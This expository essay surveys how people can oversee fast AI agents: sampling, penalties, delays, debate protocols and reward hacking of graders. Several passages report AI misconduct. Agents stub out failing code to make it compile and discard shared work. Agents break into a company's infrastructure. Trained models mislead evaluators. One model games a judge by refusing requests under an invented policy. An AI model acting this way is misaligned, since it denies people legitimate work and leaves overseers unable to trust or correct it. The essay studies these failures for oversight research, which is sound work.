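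Sumner read a lot of the code himself, comparing the two versions side by side, but he spent much of his time watching how the agents worked. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. To do this, he had to detect the problem and know the domain well enough to recognise a bad excuse. Changing the instructions let him correct far more code than he could have read.

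The port broke at least 19 things, all since fixed. Most of these faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one of Zig's checking commands always runs the step inside it, but its Rust counterpart leaves that step out of the released program. The port lost a necessary step this way, so a feature for updating web pages during development sometimes failed. A person comparing the two versions could easily have missed this, so reading every line slowly would not have guaranteed a better result.

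### Reading a sample

An overseer who can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose she reviews 5% of an agent's actions and recognises 60% of the violations she reads. She then catches 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%, of all violations. If the agent commits 100 violations and her chance of catching each is independent of the others, the chance that she catches at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that an agent repeatedly breaks a rule, though on average the overseer first catches it only at the 33rd violation. Sampling is a poor defence against a single decisive act, which she would miss 97% of the time. Even if she read every action, she would miss 40% of such acts.

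The 95% also depends heavily on each violation having an independent chance of being caught. Suppose she always recognises six kinds of violation out of ten and never recognises the other four. She still catches 3% of violations overall if all ten kinds are equally common. But if the agent repeats one kind, chosen at random, 100 times, there is a 40% chance that she can't recognise it. Her chance of catching the agent at least once drops to about 60%, and reading a larger sample would hardly raise it.

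She can do better by choosing what to read. If a monitor picks out the most suspicious 5% of actions, and these contain 80% of the violations, she catches 48% of all violations instead of 3%. The result then depends on how well the monitor detects violations as well as how well she verifies them. Some random checks still make sense, since otherwise she would never see a violation the monitor doesn't flag. The agent also mustn't know which actions she will read, or it could behave well only in those.

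### Penalties when detection is rare

A small chance of being caught may still deter a system if the penalty is large enough. Saunders traces this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must become more severe as it becomes less certain. Under his proposal the penalty has to exceed g/p, where g is what the system gains from a violation and p is the chance of detection. With a 3% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 33 times the gain. If the overseer reviews only 1% of actions, p falls to 0.6% and the penalty must be more than 167 times the gain.

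The size of a penalty is often limited. If the largest practical penalty is ten times the gain, the chance of detection has to be above 10%. An overseer who recognises 60% of the violations she reads would then need to review more than a sixth of all actions.

No penalty is enough to deter a kind of violation that the overseer never recognises, because p is zero and the expected gain remains g. Penalties work by changing what a system learns in training, or because the system understands them and wants to avoid them. Fining a deployed model that has stopped learning doesn't by itself change its behaviour. A system that expects one act to put it beyond its overseer's control has no reason to be deterred by a later penalty.

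A system that isn't sure whether it is breaking a rule creates a different problem. Saunders imagines an AI that has to write a critical analysis without plagiarising, but can't read every book in the library. An essay on Shakespeare might accidentally resemble several existing books, and each resemblance gives the overseer another chance to detect plagiarism. The AI may therefore write about an obscure blog post instead, even though the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable. It also has a reason to prefer work in which any faults would be hard to find. Saunders would prefer to penalise the probability that an action is forbidden, but the overseer would then need to know how likely it was to detect a violation. A deliberately low estimate of that likelihood would still deter known violations, but would remove only some of the AI's excessive caution.

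Saunders also suggests sampling a system's behaviour over time. The overseer shuts the system down at a random moment, inspects its memory, and penalises it if it was planning to disable the shutdown button or was hiding information. The random timing prevents the system from preparing for the inspection. But the method works only if the system is safe and transparent at the start and the overseer can detect any attempt to change that.

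### Waiting before irreversible steps

Sampling and penalties usually operate after an action has taken effect. About two minutes into the main run of the Bun port, one agent set aside uncommitted work in the shared code, another brought it back, and then an agent ran a command that discards such work. In the busiest hour, the agents saved 695 sets of changes, about one every five seconds. Sumner couldn't have judged each one as it came in. He changed the instructions to ban the commands involved in that incident, so nobody would need to react in time. To write a rule like this, an overseer has to know which actions are dangerous, but she doesn't have to be fast.

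A delay serves the same purpose for actions that an overseer can't simply ban. Sumner merged the port on May 14 but didn't feel confident enough to release it. Over the following weeks, his team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and fed huge numbers of generated inputs to the parts of Bun that read files. Anthropic's coding tool adopted the new version on June 17. On July 8, 55 days after the merge, Bun still offered it to the public only as a test version.

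Delaying everything doesn't work if reviewers are permanently slower than the agents. Someone who reads 400 lines an hour gets through 3,200 in an eight-hour day. At Bun's rate, she would be about 500,000 lines behind after 11 days, and the backlog would grow by another 46,000 each day. Delaying only the steps that nobody can undo is more practical. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 20 of them are irreversible, one person has 24 minutes to review each of those. Somebody needs the domain knowledge to identify those actions correctly, including any that look harmless one at a time but can't be undone together.

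The delay also has to be long enough for somebody to find the problem. Anthropic's first scan of its transcripts missed one of the four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. Other developers can't learn from an incident until they hear of it, which can also take time. On July 19, 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents used one another's work to gain unauthorised access to the company's own research infrastructure. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) shared OpenAI's brief report on the breach in November, more than three months later. OpenAI may have published the report before then, and may have discovered the breach much earlier.

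### Longer pieces of work

Reading volume and thinking time are easy to confuse because both are measured in hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems isn't a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each take one. A task is long in METR's sense only if it is hard to split into independent parts, as when each fix to a complicated program reveals a new problem. By this standard, much of the Bun port was high in volume but not especially long, since the agents could translate most of its 1,448 files separately.

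*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's November update, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Time horizons, the lengths of the tasks models can finish, were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The length of a time horizon is less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. A horizon estimated at a 40-hour working week could therefore be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

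Suppose that reviewing a piece of work takes a share r of the time a person would need to produce it, and that an agent works k times as fast as a person. Then

reviewers needed per agent = r × k

METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. If an agent works five times as fast as a person (k = 5) and reviewing a task takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do it (r = 0.2), each agent needs one full-time reviewer, who spends eight hours on a 40-hour task. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be ten times as long after a year, and the 40-hour task would become a 400-hour one. The formula would still give one reviewer per agent, but she would need about 80 hours to understand a single piece of work. Agents fail about half of their attempts at tasks as long as their time horizon, so she couldn't assume that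 the work was sound and skim it.

The horizon for everyday work may be much shorter. Faisal also reports that the investor Ramez Naam analyzed internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. If Naam is right, reviewers at these companies currently have more trouble with the number of tasks than with the length of each.

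Some work also has no automatic test, so people have to read it themselves. Faisal describes a new task in which METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and judged none of them good enough to use. Human work also slows METR's ordinary testing, even though a computer can score most of it. The roughly 1,000 runs needed to measure one model should take about a day, but restarts, repairs and human checks for cheating typically extend the whole process to at least one to two weeks.

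## Debate: what the judge must be able to do

An overseer who has no time to read everything a system writes can ask a second system to show her where to look. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a game in which the two systems take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, systems trained to win will learn to tell the truth, even about questions the judge couldn't answer herself.

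### How one check can settle a large question

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example close to the engineer's job. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second looks for faults. The second system claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, which calls a library of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company's live system runs a different version. To settle the dispute, the engineer only has to check which version the live system runs.

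The judge has settled one dispute without understanding the rest of the change. But if the critic loses, her trust in the whole change still depends on how good the critic is.

Irving and colleagues also show how a debate can settle a question that would take the judge far too long to answer. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims that there are 82,026 prime numbers below 2²⁰ (about a million), when there are actually 82,025. The judge asks her how many are in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done a little addition and one test, instead of testing about a million numbers. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the judge would need 100 splits instead of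 more than 10³⁰ tests.

Complexity theory gives a general version of this result. Let H be the judge's procedure, which has to run in polynomial time. If one AI system offers an answer x to a question q and the judge checks it, she can handle the problems in NP, where a "yes" answer has evidence that she can check quickly. If an opponent may reply once, the answer to q is "yes" when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

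which means that Alice has some move x that convinces the judge whatever reply y Bob makes. Each further turn extends the range of problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers *PSPACE*, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in many board games.

The judge doesn't even have to read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation made of m elementary steps, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs, which takes

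log₂(m) + 3

bits, where a bit is a single zero or one. For a computation of about a million steps, that is 23 bits, and for a billion it is 33. A thousandfold increase in the system's work adds only ten bits to the judge's.

These results are close to a threshold requirement for the judge. Irving and colleagues describe "some threshold of judge performance" beyond which only the AI systems' abilities limit what debate can do, but they don't know whether people are above it. Both debaters may accept a premise that the judge wrongly rejects, and people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A judge may also lose track of a long debate, or miss a flaw in a step full of terms she doesn't know.

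The theory requires much more of the debaters than of the judge. In the PSPACE result, Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. If Alice is much stronger than Bob in practice, she may tell lies that he can't refute. With debate, the judge therefore doesn't have to match the system, but the second debater still has to match the first. A developer can arrange this by using two copies of one model.

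Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image-recognition model that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. Then two debaters who could see the whole picture each named a digit, one of them falsely, and took turns revealing pixels. Without retraining, the judge chose the correct digit in 88.9% of pictures. This figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about them, a restriction that doesn't apply to most arguments in words.

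### When neither side can find the flaw

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. In 2020, Barnes described what can happen if he doesn't, which researchers call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. For example, a number might be the product of two secret primes, each 300 digits long. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that no range contains a factor.

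Both debaters know that Alice is wrong. But Bob has to name a range that contains a factor, then the part of that range that contains it, and so on. This amounts to factoring the number, so he will almost certainly fail. The judge could run the fast test herself in this case, but most arguments have no such shortcut. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, arguments of this kind arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing them.

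*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the debaters write out a full argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent points to a faulty step, and the judge asks for human judgement on a fixed number of points, however long the argument is. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and needs only polynomial effort, not much more than it takes to solve the problem. To train a model to write legal contracts, for example, a company could show human raters a few sentences of each contract instead of all of it.

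Alice couldn't defend her claim about the 600-digit number this way, because her argument would have to deal with every possible factor. But arguing this way also makes more work for honest debaters. A programmer defending a code change would have to explain in advance why every part of it works, including the parts nobody was going to question.

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the debate short by changing Bob's role. Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob only estimates the probability of each. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The larger the error she exposes, the larger her reward.

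Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob says that one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she earns little. If she splits that subclaim into ten more in the same way, his error shrinks to about one point. Bob can therefore defeat a bad argument without finding the flaw, as long as he knows how doubtful the argument is.

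The weakness of this method is that Bob can also defeat some good arguments by doubting many small steps. To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that is *stable*. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

for some small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, because it could fail with certainty only if each favourable study had at least a one-in-four chance of being wrong. By contrast, a chain of 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to sink the conclusion. When an argument is unstable, the method rejects it even if it is true, which is the safer mistake.

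Bob's task also requires much more computation if Alice uses many subclaims. The bound on his computation contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and over ten billion for ten, so in practice Alice would have to use only a few at a time. Three of the co-authors found an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the proof and corrected it in the July 2026 revision.

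Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on two equally able debaters, one of them truthful. They use a single system and a judge who asks it questions. This can't work for every problem, but it works when the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small share of the human judgements behind it change. If a dishonest system would have to falsify more than 5% of those judgements to change the conclusion, 59 random checks have at least a 95% chance of catching it. The full method also has to confirm that the system asked the right questions. People can make a conclusion more robust by asking several judges the same question and taking the majority answer.

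### What the first experiments had in common

The early tests of debate in human language mostly used QuALITY, the questions about long stories that Bowman and colleagues had used for sandwiching. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer these questions. In 2023 Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the story, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

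Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge could see the whole problem. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy there, and it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that part of the earlier benefit came from debaters finding evidence rather than from better checking. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence of a hidden story gives the judge a fact she had no other way to get. If she can already see the whole problem, the debater has to help her reason about it, which is harder. Both situations matter for oversight, because an engineer may not have seen the log of what an agent did, or she may have the agent's code but be unable to follow it.

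Consultancy may also have been too weak a comparison in some of these studies. If researchers assign the consultant an answer, it often has to defend one it would never have given.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hiding anything from the judge or forcing any model to lie. A strong model, the *proposer*, solved a problem and argued for its answer. A *critic*, another copy of the same model, decided for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy condition, the judge heard only the proposer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, so the researchers could check every verdict against a known answer.

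They didn't score the judges by accuracy, because a judge that accepts everything looks good when most answers are right. Instead they used *F1*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated F1 once for correct answers and once for incorrect ones, then averaged the two scores to get *macro-F1*. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is 70% accurate. Its F1 is 82% for correct answers but zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 41%.

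| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy (macro-F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |

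Debate clearly helped the first three judges and had no measurable effect on the other two. The judge's own skill at the problems doesn't explain the difference. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight yet gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B could solve well over half of its problems and gained almost nothing. Solving an ARC puzzle means discovering the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. If a critic says that the proposer's rule gives the wrong colour in one corner of an example grid, the judge can check that corner even if it couldn't discover the right rule itself.

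According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when two conditions hold. The first is that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to gain from listening to the critic. The models in all five pairs were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

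The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The three judges that benefited had worked through it in at least 91% of the reviewed debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the share was 82% in consultancy but only 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it dropped from 67% to 53%. These two judges checked less when there was a critic, much as people can become less careful when an AI system explains its answer.

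Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment doesn't show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues stress that their explanation is a hypothesis, since they tested only five pairs. The three pairs that benefited also contained the most capable models, and the logic puzzles were much harder than the code, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two conditions from those of broader differences in ability.

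The size of the gain also depends on the instructions. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-35B a simpler prompt, its gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because its consultancy score rose while its debate score hardly changed. Part of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that lowered the consultancy score.

Replacing this judge with a stronger one, Qwen3.5-122B, had a similar effect. The consultancy score rose from 69.2% to 80.5%, while the debate score rose only from 83.3% to 83.7%. The smaller judge with a critic therefore did slightly better than the larger judge without one. Once a critic was available, more general ability in the judge raised the score very little on these problems, as one would expect if the smaller judge had already passed a threshold.

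Most of the benefit came from the judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers is especially valuable when the verdicts serve as rewards in training.

The critic's opening statement provided all of this benefit. At least 94% of the time, judges who read only that statement reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate. A company that wants a verdict on one piece of work could therefore ask for a single critique without rebuttals, though rebuttals may still matter in disputes that take many steps to narrow down.

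An unreliable answer key can make debate look harmful. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. They traced the problem to faulty tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, but its automatic test passed only programs that returned one date too few. Both debaters wrote sensible programs and the judge accepted them, so all three were scored as wrong.

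### Debates before human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who start with mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up. About half the judges began with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

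Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The human judges were non-experts recruited online, who chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. The study had 507 judges across five experiments, but its main result comes from the 92 who each read one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

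The numbers of people who changed their minds make the contrast clearer.

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

People who read a debate were about three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. People with a consultant, who argued for only one side, gave up right and wrong answers equally often. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, but their accuracy did not improve. An overseer who hears only one side may therefore feel well informed but judge no better than before.

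Even so, 57.6% is not a high score when there are only two options. A group of this size would do at least as well about 9% of the time by tossing coins. The debate group also started from a lower level than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The result is good evidence that debate moved people toward the correct answers, but not that it made them reliable judges.

The judges' confidence after a debate helped somewhat in deciding which verdicts to trust. Carro and colleagues combined these judges with others who had read debates before a group discussion, and 61.3% of them were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher, 75% were right, but this group made only 28% of the judgements. An organisation could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, though one in four of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

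### AI judges and panels

The AI judges had much more knowledge of these subjects than the people did. When nobody had given them a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after the debates, a statistically significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that might be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Three small open models became less accurate, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

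Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief about each subject. In this condition, debate significantly helped the AI judges GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not GPT-5.2. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, since whether debate helped depended on both the model and its instructions.

Irving and colleagues had suggested using several judges and taking a majority vote. If three judges are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

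3p² − 2p³

If three judges decide independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time. Voting improves accuracy only when each judge is right more than half the time, so a panel can't replace the minimum skill each judge needs.

To test human panels, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into groups of three who had read the same debate, and combined the answers they had already given. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy was 45.8% before and 65.3% after. Individual judges in the same experiments were right about 59% of the time after a debate. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time, so most of the improvement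 came from the debates and only a few points from voting.

In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. The discussion didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

None of the voting methods significantly helped AI judges. Weighted voting by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.3%, and a panel of seven did no better. The copies' errors were far from independent, because they had the same training and, in half of the panels, the researchers had given most of them the same false belief. Requiring the three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

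Discussion helped when the judges differed. In panels of seven drawn from five models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. Judges in a minority switched 28% of the time when their answer was wrong and 11% of the time when it was right. In panels of seven identical models, those figures were 9% and 17%, so judges in a minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, and the researchers can't say how much of the improvement came from that.

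### Why general ability and judging skill came apart

It's tempting to conclude from Carro and colleagues' results that people are better judges than AI models even though they know less. But a judge who starts out knowing more has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. If a is the judge's accuracy before the debate, c is the share of wrong answers she corrects, and l is the share of right answers she abandons, then

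accuracy afterwards = a(1 − l) + (1 − a)c

The people who read debates started at 41% accuracy (a), corrected 35% of their wrong answers (c) and abandoned 11% of their right ones (l). With the same c and l, a judge who started at 85% would finish at 81%, which isn't much better than Claude Sonnet 4's 79%. Any judge who started above 77% and changed her mind at these rates would become less accurate. A better-informed judge would probably abandon fewer right answers, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Still, much of the difference between the people and Claude Sonnet 4 could come from their starting accuracy rather than how well they judged.

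This doesn't explain Gemma-3-4B. It started at 72% and would have finished at about 74% if it had changed its answers at the human rates, but it ended up no better than chance. It also doesn't explain GPT-5.2, which started at almost the same level as Claude Sonnet 4 and improved. These models seem to differ in how well they distinguish good reasons to change an answer from bad ones.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works better when it gives the judge information she lacks than when she has to revise a belief she holds. This fits the earlier experiments with hidden stories, and it may explain why the human judges benefited from debate, since most of them knew little about the subjects. They also mention Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models trained to answer questions directly. If so, practice at judging might help such models more than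 greater knowledge.

A judge's general ability still matters. More capable judges did better in Engels and colleagues' Debate game, and the small open models in Carro and colleagues' study may have been too weak to evaluate Claude Opus 4.5's arguments. But above some minimum, the ability to check a specific claim seems to matter more than the ability to answer the original question. Gemini 3 Flash could check claims well enough to benefit from debate, even though it had very little ability to answer the original question itself.

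An organisation can measure the relevant skills before it relies on a judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend using the kind of work the judge will see to test whether the critic spots wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. For the engineer, this could mean reviewing 50 old code changes whose faults the company already knows, with a critic that is sometimes wrong. The company would then see whether she accepts the critic's false objections as readily as its true ones, which it couldn't learn from her programming skill alone.

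## Training against an overseer: how weak points are exploited

Testing a judge on old work shows how often the judge errs on that work. If its verdicts are then used as rewards in training, the work changes, because the system produces more of whatever the judge accepts, including any kind of bad answer the judge accepts by mistake. The judge's weakest relevant skill may therefore matter more than its average. This is the best remaining argument for the dominance requirement, since an overseer with no weak skill would seem to leave the system nothing to exploit.

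### A grader with one weak skill

Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and rejects 95% of wrong answers written in a plain tone, but only 40% of those written in a very confident one. At first, only 2% of wrong answers sound very confident, so the grader rejects 93.9% of wrong answers overall and looks reliable.

Now suppose the system answers half its questions correctly. It earns a reward on 52.5% of questions if it uses a plain tone and 80% if it uses a confident one. To reach 80% in a plain tone, it would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to 79%. Changing its tone is much easier, so it will probably learn to do that. The table shows the effect of training on this grader and on two improved versions.

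| Grader | Wrong answers rejected before training | Wrong answers rejected after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | 40% |
| Rejects 99% of plain wrong answers | 97.8% | 40% |
| Rejects 80% of confident wrong answers | 94.7% | 80% |

A buyer who compared averages would choose the second grader, although the third rejects twice as many wrong answers once the system has adapted.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a related result about qualities that a grader doesn't measure at all. They build on a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort towards tasks that are easy to measure. If quality i has a true weight of wᵢ and the grader gives it a weight of rᵢ, the system behaves as if the weight were

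λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the score drives its behaviour. For an unmeasured quality, only (1 − λ)wᵢ remains. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the grader measures one of them correctly, and λ is 0.5. The weights are then 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the system puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality instead of 50%.

In this example total quality falls by only about 5%, so the theorem doesn't by itself imply disaster. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete goal indefinitely makes the overall result arbitrarily bad. In both models the problem comes from what the grader leaves out, and even a very intelligent grader can leave things out. Wang and Huang expect coverage to get worse as agents gain tools, because tools can also go wrong in combination.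 Going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

### People who grade in a hurry

Developers often train language models on human approval. People rate answers, a *reward model* learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program.

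After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. On the stories, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the change. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Wen and colleagues had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because people typically wrote only two or three simple ones.

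The story results have a serious flaw. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the reward models were never given the stories, and the language model was given extracts so short that about 86% to 88% didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how good they sounded. When the critics supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

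The critics repaired only one of the two story set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. The hacking also disappeared when they kept the other changes but cut the stories short again, so they can't say exactly what caused the hacking. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original study is therefore better evidence of what happens when a grader can't check correctness at all than of how often ordinary training leads models to mislead people.

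### A judge that knew the answers

A judge can also fail to use its ability to check an answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics. The judge was the same model and had no answer key. Zhou made the system answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while accuracy did not change.

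The new mistakes also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. A Qwen model more than three times as large accepted 57% of the wrong answers written before training and 77% of those written afterwards. For a panel of three models from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three models approved, the share rose from 44% to 55%.

Yet the original judge could solve 93% of these problems on its own. It was far better at the mathematics than the system it was grading, but still accepted most of the wrong answers. When told to recompute each answer, it accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before using the system's, it accepted only 1.2%. The model and its knowledge were the same in both cases, so resistance to manipulation depends on procedure as well as general ability.

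This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it helped the larger judges but slightly hurt the smallest, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The remedy would be of little use to an engineer reviewing an algorithm she couldn't have written.

Zhou's main experiment is also close to a worst case. If a is the system's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of right answers it rejects, then

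acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

A judge's score can exceed a system's true accuracy, a, by at most 1 − a. This gap can reach 80 percentage points for a system with 20% accuracy, but only 16 for one with 84% accuracy. When Zhou let the model reason at length, the gap was about nine points. In a repeat with a Gemma model, only three of five training runs produced reward hacking.

### A small model that fooled large ones

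Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. They trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce the scores of a large reference model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, used those judges to train other models, and then had the reference model grade the results.

Every model trained under a judge that didn't reason eventually hacked it. The judge's scores approached the maximum while the reference model's scores fell. Larger judges delayed the hacking and let the reference model's scores peak higher, but models with four to eight billion parameters still hacked a judge with 14 billion. Penalizing models for drifting too far from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

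A Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained under reasoning judges, kept earning higher scores from the reference model. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had learned to refuse requests. It cited an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for, added a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, and then praised the refusal as correct. The reference model gave these answers high marks even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. On a separate creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, the small model beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

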